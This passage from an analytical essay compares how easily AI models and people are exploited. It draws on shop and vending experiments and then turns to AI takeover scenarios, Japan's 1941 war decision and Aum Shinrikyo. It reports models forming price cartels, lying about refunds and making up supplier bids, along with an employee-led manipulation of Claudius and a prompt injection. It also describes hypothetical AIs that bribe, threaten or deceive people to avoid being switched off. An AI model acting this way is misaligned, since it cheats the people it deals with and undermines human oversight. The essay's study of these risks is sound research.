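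Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop as Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making a quote. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at trading with people who dealt in good faith, but employees could still trick it if they tried.

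For example, the employees held a vote to name a new AI manager for the shop. One of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. Claudius accepted this and announced that the colleague himself was now the shop's chief executive.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. They persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A paid human shopkeeper would be very unlikely to do that, but none was tested the same way, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the difference is.

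By August 2025, Andon Labs had run seven vending machines with six AI models and more than 500 users, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). All of these models are now out of date.

In a more recent trial with the public, an AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. These results are little evidence about whether people can exploit the AI, because a café with so few customers would struggle even if nobody could trick its manager.

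### Newer models in a simulated business

For newer models, the better evidence on cheating comes from simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test where a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which built the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even top models have earned only a small fraction of that. The estimate does not come from people playing against the same suppliers.

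A newer model can be easier to cheat than the one it replaces. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership" that sounded worthless. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

AI can cheat others as well as be cheated. Andon Labs had previously seen several Claude models form price cartels and lie about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 didn't lie about refunds, but it agreed with rivals to raise drink prices by about 34% and threatened a price war against those who undercut them. By August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had set a record on the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it did so while making up supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring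 refunds.

So not every model still behaves like a naive shopkeeper who tries to please everyone. But Opus 5's success at exploiting others doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. Anna could be very good at spotting Ben's habits and still have habits that he could exploit. Andon Labs also notes that Opus 4.8 often identified its setting as a simulation, which may have changed how it behaved.

### Who learns from being cheated?

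Defenders of the bound can point out that people learn during a dispute. A shopkeeper who has given away one tungsten cube and had to explain the loss will be more careful with the next customer. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues offers some evidence for this, since people grew less willing to accept an AI's wrong answers as the quiz went on. Claudius, by contrast, agreed that its discounts were a mistake and then offered them again.

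That failure may have come largely from poor memory. Anthropic said learning and memory were major difficulties in the first phase, and better tools could help. Memory may also explain part of Opus 4.8's poor performance. The model did much better when Andon Labs told it to reason less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning kept filling the limited amount of text it could work with at once. Each time, the model had to replace the record of earlier events with a summary and may have lost useful details.

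If so, developers can reduce the weakness without making the model cleverer. But nobody has measured how quickly current models and people learn from being cheated by the same opponent, so the size of any human advantage is unknown.

People don't always learn either. Someone who never discovers a fraud can't learn from it, and the people represented by weaker models in Anthropic's Project Deal mostly didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

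### Can an opponent reuse the same trick?

People also differ from one another, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose, for example, that each of a fraudster's tricks has a one-in-five chance of working on any given seller.

If the sellers are 1,000 people whose weaknesses are unrelated, every trick fools about 200 of them. If they are 1,000 identical copies of a model, a trick fools either all of them or none. A fraudster who picks one trick blindly still fools 200 on average. But if he first tries ten tricks on a single copy, he has a chance of

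$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of finding at least one that works, and he can then use it on all the others. Rehearsing on one person would not help him nearly as much, because the next person may not fall for the same thing.

There is some evidence that copies of a model share flaws. The prompt injection in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest worked against opponents that all ran on the same model. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius, the AI running its shop, an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because the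 two ran on the same model.

In practice, copies of a model differ. Operators give them different instructions, each copy responds to a different conversation, and their output is partly random. A company can also run models from several developers, which helps as long as those models don't share the same flaw.

People also share weaknesses. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports Bond and DePaulo's conclusion that whether people believe a statement depends more on who makes it than on who is judging. Some people seem honest whether or not they are telling the truth, and participants in these studies believed credible-looking liars more often than truthful people who seemed untrustworthy. A fraudster who looks honest therefore has an advantage over almost everyone he meets. A trick that works on one copy of a model is more likely to work on another copy than a trick that works on one person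 is to work on another person, but no study has measured how much more likely.

### Colleagues, rules and retraining

A person at work rarely faces an opponent alone, because someone else signs the contract, checks the accounts or knows the law. Other people can correct an AI in the same way. When an employee proposed that Claudius agree now on a price for onions to be bought in January, both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

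Anthropic found that forcing Claudius to follow set procedures was one of the most useful changes it made. It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI working alone with a person who has a manager, an accountant and a lawyer. Someone alone on the phone with a fraudster lacks these too. The Cash episode suggests that a second AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of three checkers. It gets past all three 0.8% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they are copies that always fail together.

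AI has some advantages over people in correcting failures. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can make changes in days that would take an organisation months. Because copies of a model are alike, a fraudster can reuse a trick on them, but a successful correction also reaches every copy, while warnings about a new scam have to reach people one by one.

But speed doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at avoiding fraud in simulation. Opponents may also speed up, because the more a system gains from their habits, the more reason they have to change them.

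An AI can also be as patient in its thousandth conversation as in its first, and a company can run as many copies as it can afford. That could make it hard to wear down, but it might also give opponents thousands of chances to look for a flaw, which is roughly what Ben needs in matching pennies. The only evidence on tiredness in Project Vend concerns the customers. Anthropic says the shop's results improved partly because employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so some of the apparent progress came from weaker opposition.

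### How to compare them fairly

An experiment could settle much of this by giving people and AI the same job. Both would run a shop by text message for several weeks, with the same stock, suppliers, tools and rules. The human shopkeepers would keep a share of the profit, so that they had a reason to be careful. Each shop would first serve ordinary customers and then testers who keep whatever they can extract. The basic measure would be

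$$\text{loss to exploitation} = \text{profit with ordinary customers} - \text{profit with paid testers},$$

with the same number of customers in each stage. Two sellers with equal profits in the first stage might have very different losses in the second.

The testers would need equal time to study each kind of seller. They have a lifetime of practice at persuading people, but may know much less about how to manipulate a particular model. Researchers should also report losses after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. An AI that does as well as people for the first ten attempts but loses far more by the thousandth could be safe to use in a single negotiation but not in a public shop.

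Whenever a trick worked, the researchers would try it again on the same seller a week later to see whether the seller had learned. They would also try it on other people, other copies of the model and models from other companies to see how widely the flaw is shared. In some shops, a second person or AI would have to approve unusual deals, so that the researchers could separately measure the benefit of working in an institution.

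A shop is still much simpler than a peace negotiation, and its profits are easy to count. The results would also go out of date quickly. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were only one version apart, so researchers would have to repeat the AI half of the experiment with each new model.

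## Must AI beat adaptive humans, or only match flawed experts, to cause a catastrophe?

An AI that customers can easily cheat makes a bad shopkeeper, but it may still be dangerous, depending on what it would have to do to cause a catastrophe. If it had to outwit governments that were watching it and had their own AI tools, its weaknesses would give them a good chance of stopping it. But if it only had to do a job that flawed people do today, such as commanding an army, the same weaknesses might increase the danger.

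Under the matching standard, AI becomes dangerous once it performs as well as human experts, while the beating standard requires it to prevail over humans who respond and use AI tools themselves. Human failure matters more under the matching standard because it lowers the level that AI has to reach. Under the beating standard, people who often make mistakes alone may still win when they work together.

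### Human-level AI in very large numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky takes a position close to the matching standard. He leaves aside why AI systems might attack people and asks only whether they could win. He assumes that no AI has abilities far beyond human ones, and that each system can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer.

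His argument depends on the fact that developing an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's cost estimates, Karnofsky calculates that whoever developed the first human-level model could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. The figures are rough because they assume that such a model arrives around 2036, but the argument holds as long as the number of copies is enormous.

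One objection is that people could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky answers that the AIs might bribe, threaten or persuade people to rent computers for them, or make a company believe that its AIs were working normally. Another objection is that many governments and companies will have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He thinks having many AIs doesn't help if they cooperate against humans. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

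These answers assume that AI is already good at politics. Recruiting allies and hiding a conspiracy are adversarial tasks, and Karnofsky's human-level AI can do them as well as a capable person. So the essay doesn't address what would happen if the relative reading of the bound were true and AI matched people at engineering but did much worse at strategy. Hundreds of millions of such AIs could still build a great deal, including weapons, but they might be easy to divide or deceive.

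### Better than the best groups of humans

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, tries to define the point at which humanity would have lost control to AI. It proposes watching for AI agents that can outdo the most capable human groups at "real-world strategic action", which includes predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. Such an agent could lack many other abilities, because it could pay people to do whatever it can't.

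The post predicts that threats to humanity's survival will come no sooner than the first agents that match humans at strategy, and probably soon after. On this view, AI can be dangerous once it has matched people, even before it surpasses them, but people lose control only when it does surpass them.

Readers raised two difficulties in the comments. The first was that people will have AI too, so the best groups of humans will keep getting better, and AI might never overtake them. The author accepted that this was possible but didn't put much hope in it, because AI systems could copy most of the methods that make people more effective. (Devices that connect a brain to a computer would be an exception.)

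The second difficulty was that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money couldn't do much. The author replied that strategic ability depends on the situation, so an agent without resources wouldn't meet the definition. The reader then agreed that an agent with, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

That reply makes the definition more realistic but less useful for testing the proposed bound. If resources count as part of strategic ability, a mediocre planner with a huge army might pass the test and a brilliant one with no resources would fail it. The bound is about skill, so we need to know how much of the harm comes from skill and how much from the resources the planner already has.

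Barak and Edelman, who argued that politics is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much, also think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt the second would do much better, because both have the same technical help and long-term strategy offers little room for improvement. By the same reasoning, an AI that tried to seize power would face people who had used their own AI to secure their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

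This comparison assumes that the AIs people use as engineers and advisers are loyal. If a hostile AI could take control of them, or if they shared its aims, relying on them would make people more vulnerable. In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the AIs that people turn to for help may be on the hostile AI's side. Whether that would happen depends on the AIs' goals and how well people secure them, so even a precise measurement of their strategic skill wouldn't answer the question.

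AI systems could also match human experts individually but beat them collectively. A hundred million copies, each as capable as a skilled person, might together beat the best human organisations, as Karnofsky expects. But adding copies increases labour more reliably than it improves judgment, since copies of a model may share the same flaws.

### Three routes to a catastrophe

Which standard applies depends on how the harm would come about.

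| Route to harm | Opponent | Is strategic skill the limiting factor? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or company gives power to an AI | At first nobody, then the rivals of that state or company | No, because the power comes with the role | Matching, or even less |
| A person uses AI for a technical attack | Police and intelligence agencies, who may not know about the plan | Mostly not, because technical skill is harder to obtain | Matching, compared with technical experts |
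| An AI acts against people who are alert and united | Governments and companies with AI tools of their own | Yes, unless the AI has far greater resources | Beating |

A government could put an AI in charge of its air defences without the AI having to defeat anyone. People who lead successful coups often start with soldiers the state has put under their command, and an AI could receive power in the same way. It may not even need to match human experts, as long as the people in charge believe it does.

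Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from medicine to explain why institutions are slow to adopt complex AI where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example also shows that hospitals used a badly performing tool because the tests had made it look good.

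Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness, as happened with self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. This is encouraging, but car crashes are easy to see, while an AI's bad advice to a foreign ministry might go unnoticed for years. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, although handing power to AI could do the most damage there.

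Once an AI has power, being easy to exploit makes it more dangerous. If a hostile group learned how to trick an AI commander into responding to a missile attack that isn't happening, the group could start a war without having any missiles itself. The adversarial half of the bound could be entirely correct in that case and still offer no protection.

In a technical attack, a person chooses the target and the timing, and AI helps with the science. The person needs enough strategic sense to avoid arrest, but the hardest part may be making a weapon that works. Chemicals and bacteria don't change their behaviour to outwit a scientist, and experiments show whether a method works. A supporter of the bound should therefore expect AI to become good at this work. The danger depends on whether AI can give an amateur the abilities of an expert, which is a form of the matching standard.

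An AI most clearly needs to beat adaptive humans when it acts openly against people who know about the threat and cooperate to stop it. They can shut down data centres, freeze bank accounts and change their plans when the AI adapts. An AI with known weaknesses would probably lose, unless it had enough copies or weapons to succeed despite its mistakes.

But people may not be alert or united. A government might hesitate to switch off its AI systems if it thought a rival would keep using theirs. Some people might side with the AI because it had made them rich. And an AI could start with power that people gave it and turn against them later, so it would never have had to compete with them for that power.

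### Japan's decision for war in 1941

An AI that merely matches flawed experts is alarming only if flawed strategists cause catastrophes. Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 seems a clear example, because Japan chose to fight a country with about ten times its industrial capacity.

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study published by the US Army War College, describes how Japan and the United States came to war. Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and in July 1941 it occupied the south of French Indochina. The United States responded with a trade embargo that cut off about 80% of Japan's oil, and would restore trade only if Japan left both Indochina and China. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii so that it couldn't interfere.

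They knew they would probably lose a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned about two months earlier that "we must not start a war with so little chance of success". The leaders hoped that a bloody fight from island to island would make the Americans give up, and many thought Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure a long war. The army had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, because it considered fighting the Americans the navy's job.

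The historian Eri Hotta says in Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013) that Japan had no plan for ending the war. Its leaders expected the Americans to offer a settlement after heavy early losses. But the attack on Pearl Harbor united Americans, who had been deeply divided about fighting. Four months earlier, the House of Representatives had extended military conscription by a single vote. Japan's leaders had misjudged how an opponent would respond, which is the kind of mistake that makes adversarial domains hard.

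But some historians think the decision was less foolish than it looks. Record cites Scott Sagan, who argues that it was rational given the leaders' goals. They saw only two options, giving up their empire or fighting at poor odds, and debated these at 56 high-level meetings between April and December. Waiting would have made the odds worse. In late 1941 Japan's navy had about 70% of the tonnage of the whole American navy, and the Japanese correctly projected that this would fall to 30% by 1944.

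Japan's leaders may have chosen rationally in late 1941, as Sagan argues, but their own earlier decisions had left them with such bad options. By then they had invaded China without a way to win, allied themselves with Germany and occupied Indochina. Even in late 1941 they could have given up part of the empire, but they treated that as unthinkable. The war is therefore better evidence of poor strategy over a decade than of one stupid decision.

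The way the government worked also contributed to the failure. Hotta describes leaders who doubted that Japan could win but acted confident in front of younger officers, whom they feared. The emperor later said he had kept silent because he thought a veto would lead to a coup. In *Japanese organisational decision making in 1941*, Hatashin (2012) proposes that the leaders did not really want the war but failed to stop the movement towards it for organisational and bureaucratic reasons. If so, a more accurate forecaster might have made little difference. Yamamoto had already given an accurate warning, but the attack he had planned went ahead.

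Resources mattered as much as judgment. At the time of Pearl Harbor, Japan had ten aircraft carriers and ten battleships in the Pacific, while the United States had three carriers and eight battleships. Japan also had 700,000 troops in Manchuria alone. Its leaders could not have started an ocean war without a navy, whatever they believed, and with better judgment they might not have wanted to. The war needed both the navy and the poor judgment, so we can't say what share of the harm came from each.

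The leaders inherited that navy from a state that had spent decades developing its industry and armed forces. An AI that took over a command would inherit its forces in the same way, so Japan is good evidence that a flawed strategist with delegated power can cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about an AI that starts with nothing.

The Americans made serious mistakes too. Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, thought no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from an attack. President Roosevelt kept the fleet in Hawaii to deter Japan, which put it within reach of Japanese aircraft. So Japan's first strike succeeded against an opponent that was neither fully alert nor united, but Japan lost the war once the Americans were both.

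By then the war had killed millions of people. An attacker who loses can still cause a catastrophe, but the beating standard covers only whether the attacker would win. Winning matters more if the feared outcome is humanity permanently losing control of its future, because a defeated AI wouldn't be in charge afterwards.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had to gather its own resources. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in the mid-1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, members released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,800.

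Much of what the cult did was inept. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. Members looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes. They also tried to make biological weapons, producing an estimated 450 tonnes of one liquid. It had no effect on mice, but they still sprayed large amounts of it near government buildings and American naval bases. None of the cult's biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never had a harmful strain of the bacteria.

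The subway attack was a strategic failure as well. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) says that members of Japan's armed forces told the cult about a coming police raid, and that it attacked the subway in response. Police still raided its buildings two days later, and eventually arrested about 400 members, including most of the leaders.

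The cult's biological programme failed despite plenty of money and people. The Japanese government estimated the cult's assets at about $1 billion, and Bleek puts its membership in Japan at around 10,000 by 1995. Its "ministry" of science reportedly had more than 300 members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) studied the programme with help from former insiders. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a trained chemist can work from a recipe. The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The head of the biological work had studied viruses and, according to Bleek, lacked practical experience with bacteria.

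So the main limit on the harm was technical. A capable microbiologist might have made the bacteria dangerous, but better political judgment would not have. If AI could do the microbiologist's job, a cult with equally poor judgment could do far more damage. How likely this is depends on how well AI can help with practical laboratory work and how well developers prevent such use.

Aum was good at recruiting, though. Asahara persuaded thousands of people, including trained scientists, to join, and many gave him everything they owned. Senate investigators found strong evidence that the cult also used drugs and sleep deprivation to win and keep followers, but building an organisation this large still took social skill. An AI that was bad at persuading people would have to get money and helpers another way, or serve someone like Asahara who already had them.

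The harm was also much smaller than in most scenarios of AI catastrophe. The two gas attacks killed 21 people. Aum shows that poor strategists can carry out a serious attack on a modern city, but not that they can threaten a whole country.

Two famous disasters can show that poor strategists sometimes cause great harm, but not how often. To estimate that, we would also need to count the reckless governments that backed down and the violent cults that achieved nothing, and estimate how many attempts to expect.

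### Many attempts with a small chance of success

A low chance of success gives little comfort if many people or AI systems keep trying. If $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose there are 20 attempts and the first has a 5% chance of success. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure for any of these routes. The overall chance that at least one attempt succeeds then depends on what happens after each failure.

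| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attackers learn, and the chance rises by a tenth after each failure | 96% |
| Nothing changes, and the attempts are independent | 64% |
| Defenders learn slowly, and the chance falls by a tenth after each failure | 36% |
| Defenders learn quickly, and the chance halves after each failure | 10% |
| All 20 attempts share the same strengths and flaws, so they succeed or fail together | 5% |

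If defenders halve the attacker's chance of success after each attempt, the chances are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. These add up to less than 10% however many attempts there are, so the total risk stays below 10%. If the chance instead stays at 5% per attempt, the total risk keeps rising towards certainty. How quickly defenders learn can therefore matter more than how weak the attacker is at first.

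For technical attacks by separate people, a reasonable starting assumption is that nothing changes from one attempt to the next. The attackers may not know about one another, and defenders can't learn from a failure they don't notice. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a building where Aum was trying to spray anthrax. Police took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

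Aum kept learning. After its biological attacks failed, it put more effort into chemical weapons, which killed people in 1994 and 1995. Its chance of success was probably rising, as in the first row of the table. AI could speed up this kind of learning by helping attackers work out why an attempt failed.

But defenders can slow an attacker down even by accident. In 1990 police who didn't know about Aum's weapons arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't resume the biological work until 1992. Bleek concludes that responding firmly to smaller crimes may help prevent larger ones.

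The assumption that defenders halve the chance is more plausible when an AI acts against people who are alert and united. A takeover attempt that failed in public would give governments a strong reason to shut systems down, and developers could correct every copy of the model. But this depends on people recognizing the attempt for what it was. They might mistake it for an ordinary fault and fix only the part that broke.

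An AI might also avoid making 20 weak attempts. Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to rebels who avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. Humans might then have few failures to learn from, and the first serious attempt might have a much better chance than 5%. But waiting takes patience, secrecy and good judgment about when to act, so this version of the threat requires more strategic skill.

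Suppose 20 governments each put an AI in charge of a weapons system, and each system has a 5% chance of a disastrous failure. The "attempts" in this case are failures that nobody intended. If the governments use unrelated models, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%, but the chance that all 20 systems fail is practically zero. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any disaster is only 5%, but all 20 systems would fail at once. Unrelated models are therefore riskier if a single failure could start a nuclear war, while a shared model is riskier if the world could survive one failure but not 20.
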